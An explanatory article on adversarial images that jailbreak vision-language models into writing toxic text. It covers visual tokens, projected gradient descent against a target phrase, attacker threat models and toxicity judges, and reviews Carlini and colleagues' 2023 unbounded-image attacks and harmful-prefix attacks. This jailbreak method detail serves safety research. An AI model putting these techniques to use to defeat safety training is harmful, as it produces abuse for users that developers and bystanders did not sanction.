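# Unbounded adversarial images, toxic output and the malicious user

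## How images enter a language model, and how they can be made adversarial

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned pages, and answer questions about what is on a screen. Developers usually train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way is called aligned. An adversarial image is designed to make a model behave in a way its developer does not want. In much of the research on aligned models, the unwanted behaviour is toxic text, meaning abusive, hateful or threatening language. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, chose toxicity mainly because a program can check for it, at least roughly.

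Adversarial images are older than vision-language models. For about a decade before 2023, researchers had built them against image classifiers, programs that label pictures, and had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could produce almost any wrong label. A language model that accepts images gives an attacker more possible targets, because its output is free text. It also widens the range of possible attackers to include both a malicious user, who operates the model and wants the forbidden output, and a malicious third party, who plants an image that an honest user later gives to the model. A planted image usually has to look ordinary, but a malicious user has nobody to fool and may submit coloured noise. Researchers therefore place different limits on the image, from allowing only invisible edits to allowing any change.

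### From pixels to vectors

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a vector (a list of up to several thousand numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. The model's layers process the prompt's vectors and produce a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can process an image only as a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a token's vector.

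LLaVA, an early open model that several attack studies of 2023 used, shows the simplest way to get them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined two existing networks: CLIP, a vision encoder that had learned to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna, a chat model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a list of features for each; call these features Z. A single matrix W then converts them into vectors of the length that Vicuna expects:

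H = W · Z

Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on about 595,000 captioned images, with both networks frozen, so that the converted features would align with the word vectors. Then they trained W and Vicuna together on instructions about images. The vectors in H, called visual tokens, are placed in the prompt alongside the word vectors.

Most current models keep this plan and vary the details. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes a picture of 896 × 896 pixels. Its encoder cuts the picture into 4,096 patches, averaging reduces these to 256 vectors, and a linear projection converts them to the language model's width, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). About 2.4 million colour values therefore become 256 visual tokens. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of features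 into one visual token. Extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, the image vectors simply enter the context as word vectors do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

A few recent models have no separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that feeds in patches of 48 × 48 pixels through one matrix of 35 million parameters, whereas the larger models in the family use an encoder of 550 million. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) showed this model the same pictures with a matching caption, a wrong caption or no caption. The internal vectors for each picture stayed almost the same in all three cases up to the twelfth of 48 layers, which means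 the early layers do the encoder's job. With or without an encoder, every step from pixel colours to word probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights needs little else to make an adversarial image.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model trained only on internet text reproduces that text's toxicity and profanity, and it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers correct both faults with further training. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common methods at the time. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, which are refusals when the instructions are harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which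 answers people prefer, then train the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also clean the training examples. Google DeepMind removed unsafe and toxic outputs from the data for this stage of Gemma 4, whose safety policies cover hate speech and harassment, among other things.

Both methods shift the probabilities of replies rather than install a rule that forbids a sentence. After training, a refusal is by far the most likely reply to an ordinary harmful request, but the toxic reply keeps a small probability, and the shift becomes less reliable as inputs differ more from those in training. Carlini and colleagues' central complaint is that the alignment methods of the day did not specifically account for inputs optimised against the model. A jailbreak image is one that makes an aligned model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

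### The attacker's objective

The attacker picks a text y that the model should not write and looks for the image x that makes y as likely as possible. The probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose y has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.5, so that y has a probability of 0.005. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, about 5.3. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with, and the loss falls as the probability rises. If a different image raises the first token's probability to 0.8 and leaves the second at 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.9.

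Qi and colleagues write the objective for a set of target sentences y₁ to yₘ:

x* = the image x in B that minimises Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x)

The set B holds the images that the attacker may use. In an unbounded attack, B contains every valid image, that is, every grid of colour values between 0 and 255. In a bounded attack, the search starts from a given picture, and the perturbation (the difference between the adversarial image and that picture) must stay small. The usual bound, ε, is the most that any single colour value may change. A bound of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

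The standard search method is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack classifiers and to train more robust ones. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising each colour value slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then moves every value one small step in the direction that lowers the loss, returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value (the projection), and repeats. Take an image with three colour values, 100, 150 and 250, a bound of eight and a step of five. Suppose the loss falls if the first and third values rise and the second drops. One step gives 105, 145 and 255. A second step would give 110, 140 and 260, but the first two values can move only eight from where they started and no colour value can exceed 255, so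 the projected result is 108, 142 and 255. Without the bound it would be 110, 140 and 255, and the first two values could keep moving as long as the loss kept falling.

Mądry and colleagues used the same procedure, except that they stepped in the opposite direction to raise a classifier's loss on the correct label. To test whether the result depends on the starting point, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points within the bound for each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their networks classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, however, and a language model's losses over a long answer may well cluster less tightly.

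### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Pixel values are not strictly continuous, but they are close enough together for the method to work. Colour values of 140, 141 and 142 have almost the same effect on the model, so the gradient at 141 is a fair guide to what happens one step away. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a vocabulary is a set of separate tokens (262,000 of them in Gemma 4) with nothing in between. An attacker can compute a gradient for a word's vector, but a step along it leads to a vector that belongs to no word, and the nearest real word may affect the model quite differently. Text attacks therefore have to test substitutions, with the gradient as a rough hint. When Qi and colleagues pursued the same objective with text that took up as many tokens as their image, the search needed about 12 times as much computation.

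They also compare the sizes of the two search spaces. In MiniGPT-4, another small open model, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels occupies 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such pictures, against at most 10^128 texts of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of images, because most of those pictures differ in ways that hardly affect the output. A better reason to expect more from images than from text is that visual tokens need not match the vector of any word, so a picture can put the model into states that no typed prompt of the same length would produce.

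All this assumes an attacker who can compute gradients, which requires the model's weights. Researchers call this white-box access, and anyone can get it for an open-weight model by downloading the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. One workaround is to optimise an image on an open model and then try it on the closed one. An image is said to transfer if it works on a model that was not used to optimise it. Transfer is different from universality, which means that an image works across many requests to the same model. A universal image may still fail on every other model.

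### How to tell whether an output is toxic

A low loss shows that the target text has become likely, but the model's actual answers to other requests may not be toxic, so each study needs a separate test of those answers. Any errors in that test carry over into the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

The crudest test for toxic output is to search it for listed words. Carlini and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if the target word appeared anywhere in it. Anyone can repeat this check for free, but it doesn't account for the surrounding text. In one of their examples, the model swears, says it was joking and politely offers to help. They found fewer than ten doubtful cases in the outputs they inspected. The check also misses abuse that contains no listed word.

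A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled, and it gives a text a score between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service and collects its typical errors. The classifier reacts to surface features. It rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests, and it flags African-American English too often, but it misses hatred that a reader can recognise only with background knowledge. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The score also does not measure severity, and researchers often did not report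 the threshold they used to turn it into a yes or no.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving the new versions numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent. An attack study's comparison can still be valid if it scored the answers with and without the adversarial image at the same time, since much of the error then affects both sets of scores. Scores from two studies a year or two apart are much harder to compare.

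Human judges can use context that a classifier lacks, and researchers generally treat their verdict as the reference. But human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three annotators rated the severity of 80 sampled model outputs, and the correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 0.78 for final answers. Some disagreement is systematic because annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they call toxic in borderline cases.

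Researchers have therefore turned to model judges, language models that read an answer and decide whether it is harmful. Studies disagree about how accurate these judges are. In *Chain of Risk*, they agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.82 for final answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found much more variation among four judges tested on 100 answers. They missed between 2 and 50 percent of the unsafe answers and flagged between 10 and 22 percent of the safe ones. Rewriting the answers as stories raised one judge's miss rate by 24 percentage points. In *SARSteer* (2025), a comparison on 500 answers found 43 false alarms and 3 misses, and every false alarm was a refusal that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. For two of the models in *MultiBreak*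 (2026), a set of text-based jailbreak tests, two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30 percent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for model judges. It compared their verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests, most of them under text attacks. On a balanced sample the judges did little better than chance, and their false alarms inflated the attack success rates. However, people labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the audit does not measure a judge's accuracy over a whole study. It indicates how far to trust the flagged answers, which are what an attack success rate counts. People found 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful.

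Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective, which early image studies used for their scores, will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepts new usage requests only until February 2026 and offers no help with migration. No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, which again raises the problem of silent retraining. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight judges, apply a written policy that the researcher supplies, so their results depend on its wording. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear account of what it measures. They have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so new tools can be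 compared with those scores. After 2026, however, nobody will be able to run Perspective on a new model's answers or check the scores that earlier studies reported.

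## What an attacker may change: from invisible edits to any image

In the attacker's objective, B is the set of images the attacker may use. Researchers choose B for each study, and in a security study the choice should reflect what some real attacker could do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tried to work out which choices correspond to real attackers. They considered classifiers, where an attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong label, but their categories concern the input, so they apply equally well to a model that writes text.

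### Five sets of permitted inputs

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game with rules. The rules for the input depend on whether the attacker has to start from a given example and on what a person who sees the result must recognise or believe. This gives five "action spaces", ordered roughly from tightest to loosest.

The tightest setting is the *indistinguishable perturbation*, where the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to work like this, and found none. Subtlety often helps attackers, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may be repeatable for longer, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one.

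A *content-preserving perturbation* also starts from a given example, but the attacker may change it as obviously as they like, provided the content survives. Suppose someone wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and an automated system shuts down any stream that matches the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. The viewers notice these changes but accept them because they want to see the fight. They are colluding with the attacker, whose only constraint is that the match must stay watchable.

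With a *non-suspicious input*, there is no starting example, and the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for real. For example, a group of people banned from a building may need to get past cameras that scan for their faces and guards who watch for odd behaviour but don't know who is banned. Any disguise will do if it looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. A second scenario, in which a television advertisement contains a hidden command to a voice assistant, is harder to justify because it requires a wary listener in the room and a device that does not answer aloud. If the device does answer, the attacker has little reason to make the command sound innocent.

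A *content-constrained input* must carry some payload but need not look normal. Spammers build image attachments from scratch to get past filters, and the picture can look like anything as long as the advertisement is legible. Malware is another example, because the attacker can use any program that still does the damage.

The last case is the *unconstrained input*, where the attacker may use any input. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show the camera anything that might unlock it. The thief still has to make a physical object, but it doesn't have to fool a person, because nobody else is there.

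Only the two ends of this list have a fixed rank. An undetectable change to a suitable picture satisfies every other rule, and the unconstrained set contains all the rest. The order in the middle is looser, because a boxing match filmed off a television preserves its content but looks suspicious, while a plausible disguise has no payload to preserve.

### Did small perturbations match a real threat?

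Gilmer and colleagues drew up the list to criticise their own field. Well over fifty papers on defences had used the same rules, under which the attacker gets a random example and may change it by at most ε. Security was the stated reason for many of them. The usual illustration was a stop sign altered so slightly that people would not notice but a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

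They add that an attacker may not need a perturbation. Every classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong, and an attacker who can keep submitting pictures will eventually find one of these. Many defences against small perturbations lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, which made this crude attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the standard rules. The network had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, but this gave almost no protection against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable. When they altered only the background, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six attempts to find an error without access to the network's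 weights.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave the main reply about seven months later in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They concede that the small-bound rule is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but defend it as a test. A program can check whether an image lies within the bound, and if changes that small never alter the correct label, no person has to look at the result. They also think that a model which fails under a small bound will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, likewise calls resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

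Without a bound on the attacker's changes, judging an attack takes more human work. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that unmistakably showed a bird or a bicycle, and won if the model confidently chose the wrong label. Since no starting picture supplied the correct label, a panel of people had to agree on it unanimously for every entry. The organisers planned to cap each team at ten entries a day.

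The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ian Goodfellow co-authored both the critique and the guide. According to the critique, he and others introduced the small bound as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to score. They hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, which had not happened by 2018. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even the toy problem as still largely unsolved.

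The reply justifies the test but does not answer the complaint about security. Inferring that a model that fails under a small bound will also fail against real attackers also depends on what those attackers control. The inference holds for someone who uploads an image file and can set every pixel, but it is weaker for someone who has to print a picture and hold it in front of a camera, because the exact colour values may not survive.

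### Bounded, unbounded and unrestricted

For a standard colour image of fixed size, the exact sets of images open to a bounded and an unbounded attack are:

bounded: all x with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 255 for every i

unbounded: all x with 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 255 for every i

Here xᵢ is the i-th colour value of the adversarial image, sᵢ is the corresponding value in the starting image, and all values are whole numbers. The second line does not include sᵢ, so the starting image can affect the path of the search but does not restrict which images it may return. Qi and colleagues started their unbounded search from random noise. Carlini and colleagues, in their 2023 study of aligned models, described their setting as an "arbitrarily large" ε, which allows the same set of images.

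Even a large bound limits what an attacker can do to an image. At 64/255, a white pixel can fall no lower than 191, so white areas stay light and dark areas stay fairly dark. The starting picture tends to remain visible, even if the result is ugly. The 2019 guide points out that with a bound of about half the range, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Even with that bound, the attacker cannot turn a white pixel black.

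The damage a given ε does also depends on the picture. Carlini and colleagues note in the guide that people can often still read a handwritten digit with noise of 0.3 of the range, but noise of 0.2 makes most tiny colour photographs unrecognisable.

A bound also doesn't measure whether an edit preserves meaning. Moving a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every colour value by 255, yet the picture looks the same. Conversely, an edit within a bound of 8/255 can completely erase grey writing at 120 on a background of 128. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem? (2022)* makes both points about pixel distances in general, since a slight rotation can be a large change by this measure and a small change can remove an edge that people rely on.

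Classifier researchers use the word "unrestricted", somewhat confusingly, for attacks that have no pixel bound but do have other limits. Brown and colleagues' contest required images to clearly show a bird or bicycle, so it was content-constrained in Gilmer and colleagues' terms. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) invited large, visible changes that don't affect how people interpret the picture, so its entries were content-preserving.

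*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest terms, requiring both content preservation and a lack of suspicion. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and on average they must rate it as hardly more modified than untouched images. These terms seem hard to meet. Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks of this kind on 346 participants, who could tell that images from all six had been altered. An unbounded attacker can also submit coloured noise, which none of these "unrestricted" attackers could do.

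### How many images each rule allows

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If every value in the starting image is 128, a bound of 1/255 leaves three choices for each value (127, 128 or 129), so the attacker has 3^150,528 possible images, or about 10^71,820. A bound of 8/255 leaves 17 choices, from 120 to 136. Each further increase of 1/255 adds two choices until the range reaches an end of the scale, at 0 or 255.

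| Bound | Choices per colour value | Permitted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3 | about 10^71,820 |
| 8/255 | 17 | about 10^185,000 |
| 64/255 | 129 | about 10^318,000 |
| 128/255 | 256 | about 10^362,507 |
| None | 256 | about 10^362,507 |

From this grey starting image, a bound of 128/255 lets the attacker reach any image. The same bound does limit the attacker if the starting image contains pure black or pure white, since a value of 0 could rise only to 128. A bound of 255/255 never limits the attacker, whatever the starting image, because no two colour values can differ by more than 255. An attack reported "at ε = 255/255" is therefore unbounded, and the projection step in its search only keeps each value between 0 and 255.

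The usual bound of 8/255 limits each value in an image to about 7 percent of its range (17 of 256 levels). Because the limit applies to all 150,528 values at once, fewer than one in 10^177,000 of all possible images satisfies it.

These counts don't show how much an attacker gains from a larger set of allowed images, because most of the additional images are useless and even the smallest set in the table is far too large to search exhaustively. All we know in advance is that the lowest loss in a larger set cannot be higher than the lowest loss in a smaller set that it contains.

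In practice, a search may miss that lowest point. When a less limited attacker appears to do worse, Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign that the search was incomplete. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues likewise tell researchers to check that attack success never falls as the bound grows. In studies of toxic text, a less limited attacker may also appear to do worse because a lower loss on the target sentences does not guarantee more toxic answers to other requests.

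### A user who wants toxic text

The malicious user operates the model and wants it to write abuse. The change to the image need not be indistinguishable, because nobody compares the image with an original. The image need not preserve any content either, since the user wants the text and can throw the picture away. The boxing pirate has less freedom, because the pirate's viewers collude but still have to see the fight. The malicious user's image can also look suspicious, because only the user sees it. Carlini and colleagues likewise observed in 2023 that such an attack need not be stealthy. Nor does the image have to carry a payload, since the harmful content appears in the model's answer. The user can therefore choose from the unconstrained set, which matches the setting of an unbounded attack.

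Some variants again limit what the attacker can change. If the user wants the model to write insults about a particular person's photograph, and the model has to recognise what is in it, the changes must leave the content recognisable. A provider that screens incoming images for noise would impose something like the non-suspicious rule, but a program would do the checking instead of guards.

The user may also face restrictions unrelated to how the image looks. They may lack the model's weights, or lose their account after a few failed attempts. A service may also shrink or compress an uploaded image before the model receives it, and the image may then stop working if it depends on exact colour values.

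Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give two reasons for limiting an attacker in a study. A limit can reflect a practical restriction, such as valid pixel values or the need to stay undetected, or it can make the test informative. For the malicious user, the first reason supports only the limit to valid pixel values. A study may still set a small bound for the second reason, to find out how little change is enough. Any image that works within that bound is also available to the user, but a defence that holds only within it gives no assurance, because the user can make larger changes.

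The second reason is also weaker for toxic text than for labels. The 2019 guide says that an unbounded attack on a classifier should succeed every time, if only because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The label "dog" is then correct, so a success rate of 100 percent is uninformative, and the guide recommends reporting how much the attacker had to change the image instead. But a reply full of threats is unacceptable whatever the picture. Rando and colleagues argue that this holds for jailbreaks in general, since harmful output is wrong whatever the input, so there is no natural bound to impose. A success rate can therefore be informative even when the attacker may use any image.

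One exception, which Rando and colleagues mention, is a prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful text. A careless test would count this as a success, though it would reveal no new weakness. The equivalent with images is a photograph of a page of abuse and a request to transcribe it.

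## Carlini and colleagues, 2023: images that force toxic words

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini and colleagues let an attacker use any image and counted how often an aligned model then wrote a chosen toxic phrase. They first posted the paper on 26 June 2023 and last revised it in May 2024.

The study tested three text models: GPT-2, from 2019, and LLaMA and Vicuna, from early 2023. Its three image models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, date from April 2023. These image models were small open substitutes for systems that outside researchers could not yet use. OpenAI had opened GPT-4's image input to only some users, and Google had announced Gemini but not released it. The success rates come from models that are now more than three years old, but the reasoning about weak attacks has held up much better.

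### Two attackers and a third purpose

Carlini and colleagues define a malicious user as one who tries to make the model produce output that conflicts with its developer's principles, for example by jailbreaking a chatbot. This attacker does not need stealth. A malicious third party attacks a model that someone else is using. In their example, an honest user has an assistant that reads and writes emails, and the third party feeds the assistant text that makes it leak the user's mail. They say only that "there might be stricter constraints on a valid attack" by a third party.

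They then mostly set both attackers aside. They want to measure how badly an aligned model can behave on the worst possible input, whoever supplies it. They compare this with testing a self-driving car in the worst possible situation, even if nobody would try to cause a crash. Such a test can use any valid input, so the attack needs no bound and no plausible explanation of how the input reaches the model.

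Carlini and colleagues still expect their attacks to be practical for both kinds of attacker. For the image attack, this is convincing only for the malicious user, since few honest users would submit a picture of coloured noise.

In a worst-case test, one successful input proves that the model can fail, but a hundred unsuccessful ones may only mean that the attacker searched badly.

### The test for harm

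An input X causes harm, by the study's definition, if

isToxic(Gen(X)) = true

Gen(X) is the text the model generates in response to X, and isToxic is a program that returns yes or no. A model that picks its words at random can respond differently each time, so the attacker might instead require the probability of a "yes" to exceed some threshold. Carlini and colleagues avoided this complication by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. For isToxic they used the simple word search described earlier.

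An attacker cannot easily optimise this test directly. There are many possible toxic answers, and the attacker would have to generate a whole answer, token by token, and then trace the gradient back through every step. Carlini and colleagues instead fixed the first few tokens of the answer, for example a single swear word, and searched for an input that made those tokens likely. The model can score a fixed opening in one pass. An answer that opens with the swear word also contains it, so isToxic returns "yes" whatever comes next. However, forcing abuse in the very first word may be harder than steering the model towards it later.

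In practice, a harmful opening also tends to lead to a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma before and after alignment and found that the versions differed mainly in their predictions for the first few tokens. Without alignment, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of a set of harmful requests, but this fell to 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead started an aligned model's answers with harmful text, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent as the opening got longer.

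Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from about 100 percent to below 10 percent, including on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They could largely fix this without retraining by periodically inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The better-aligned models then usually stopped and refused.

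### Thirty free tokens of text

Before trying images, Carlini and colleagues tried to force toxic phrases with text. They took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of dialogues, and chose toxic phrases of one to three tokens for the model to write next. The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question, a number meant to match the later image experiments. The attacker could not change the marker after the user's message, so some fixed text always separated the attack from the answer.

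Carlini and colleagues ran two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, both of which use the model's weights. ARCA consistently did better. On GPT-2, which had no alignment training, it succeeded in 67 percent of cases when its tokens came before the question and 84 percent when they came after. On Vicuna, the only aligned model of the three tested, the rates were 6 and 8 percent.

Vicuna's alignment may explain only some of ARCA's failures. When the tokens came after the question, LLaMA, which had no explicit alignment, wrote the phrase in 61 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for Vicuna. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded on LLaMA in only 2 percent of cases, a lower rate than on Vicuna. Moving the tokens a little further from the answer was enough to make the attack fail almost every time, even on a model with no safety training.

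### Puzzles with known answers

The low rates on Vicuna could mean that the model is robust or that the attacks are weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues ran the attacks on problems they already knew had a solution.

Carlini and colleagues built these problems by finding a solution to each one first. GPT-2 almost always follows the word "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. They took many openings like "Barack" from Wikipedia and put short token sequences in front of each one, up to a million where they could not try them all. They recorded what the model wrote next and took the rarest continuation as the target, one with a probability of about one in a million. The attack passed if it found any preceding text that produced this target, whether or not the brute-force search had found the same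 text.

Brute force solves all of these puzzles by construction, but ARCA solved 11.1 percent and GBDA 3.1 percent. Carlini and colleagues then made the task easier by letting the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. ARCA's pass rate rose to 14.6 percent with twice as many tokens, 25.8 percent with five times as many, and 30.6 percent with ten times as many. GBDA's pass rate stayed below 10 percent.

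ARCA's failures on Vicuna are poor evidence that Vicuna is robust, because ARCA also missed most of the inputs known to exist in the control test. They are not evidence that Vicuna is vulnerable either, because the control test does not show whether harmful inputs for Vicuna exist.

The puzzles also differ from the real task. The targets were harmless, and brute force took too much compute to run on anything larger than GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that fails on this easier model is unlikely to succeed on an aligned one. That seems right. ARCA had forced toxic phrases out of GPT-2 in up to 84 percent of cases, but it did badly on the puzzles, where few inputs work, and working inputs are presumably rare on a well-aligned model too.

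*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but stronger attacks achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of the 12.

### The same phrases, forced with an image

For the image attack, Carlini and colleagues again used Open Assistant conversations and the same collection of toxic phrases. Each attack started from an image of random noise and used projected gradient descent to make the toxic opening more likely, stopping when it succeeded or after 500 steps.

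The attack succeeded every time on every model. MiniGPT-4 was tested with two language models, one instruction-tuned and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the success rate was the same for both.

The comparison with text is cleanest for MiniGPT-4, because its developers connected an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights, so no extra training had weakened the language model's refusals. LLaVA's developers, however, trained Vicuna further. Qi, Panda and their co-authors note that such training can erode refusals even when the examples are harmless, so it may explain part of LLaVA's weakness.

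Carlini and colleagues also gave examples of longer answers from MiniGPT-4. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, the model wrote a polite complaint if the image was ordinary noise and a stream of abuse if the noise was adversarial. When asked how to get away with a serious crime, it refused when given ordinary noise and answered when given adversarial noise, though Carlini and colleagues called its advice "rather poor" and attributed this to the model's limited competence. These examples show that the effect could go well beyond one forced word, but not how often it did.

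### An unlimited attack that barely moved the image

One might expect an attack with no effective bound to change the starting image beyond recognition. In fact the changes were tiny. Carlini and colleagues measured them by ℓ2 distortion, which is the straight-line distance between the two images if each colour value counts as one coordinate:

ℓ2 distortion = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − sᵢ)² )

If three colour values change by 3, 4 and 0, the distortion is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. Unlike the bound ε, this measure adds up the changes across the whole picture.

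The study does not state the scale of its colour values, which is needed to interpret the numbers. The scale is very unlikely to be 0 to 255, because the mean for LLaVA would then be smaller than a one-step change in a single value. The last column of the table assumes a scale of 0 to 1 and an image of 224 × 224 pixels. It shows how many steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale each value would have moved if all had moved equally.

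| Model | Attack success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Equal change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 | about 2.6 steps |
| MiniGPT-4 (human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 | about 1.8 steps |
| MiniGPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 | about 1.7 steps |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 | about 0.6 steps |

On the same assumptions, two unrelated noise images lie about 158 apart, so even the largest mean distance in the table is very short by comparison. If the scale instead centred the values on zero, as a label in the study's appendix suggests, the changes were probably smaller still.

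Distortion is the distance between the final image and the starting image, and a bound is a limit on that distance. This attack had no bound, but the distortion was still low. The search began at a noise image, moved in small steps and stopped at the first success, and the images that worked turned out to be close to the start. Carlini and colleagues see no inherent reason to keep the distortion low, and reported it to show how easy the attack is.

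The adversarial image was very close to random noise, so it still looked like noise rather than a photograph. Keeping the distortion small therefore did not disguise the attack.

The result's implications are less clear for an attacker who has to start from a photograph. Changing every value by 8/255 would give a distortion of about 12 on the assumed scale, three times the largest mean in the table. A search limited to changes of that size would therefore probably have often succeeded from the same noise images too, though a low ℓ2 distortion doesn't guarantee that every value stayed within the limit. But noise is unlike anything in the models' training pictures, and the models may refuse less reliably when given altered noise than when given a slightly altered photograph. The appendix has a few examples that appear to start from a painted portrait. After the attack, both MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA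 insulted the woman in the portrait when asked to describe the picture. Carlini and colleagues give no distortion for these examples, so the examples don't show whether such small changes to an ordinary picture would be enough.

The table also contradicts its caption's claim that LLaVA is ten times more vulnerable than the other models, because the mean distortions differ by a factor of only three to four and a half. It is also unclear whether a smaller distortion means greater vulnerability when the attacker can change the image as much as they like and succeeds every time on every model.

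### What the 100 percent covers

Each attack targeted one phrase in one conversation, so the result does not show that a single image works across many requests. Qi and colleagues tested this in the same month. Carlini and colleagues also did not test whether an image made for one model works on another, and they did not report how many attempts the 100 percent figure is based on.

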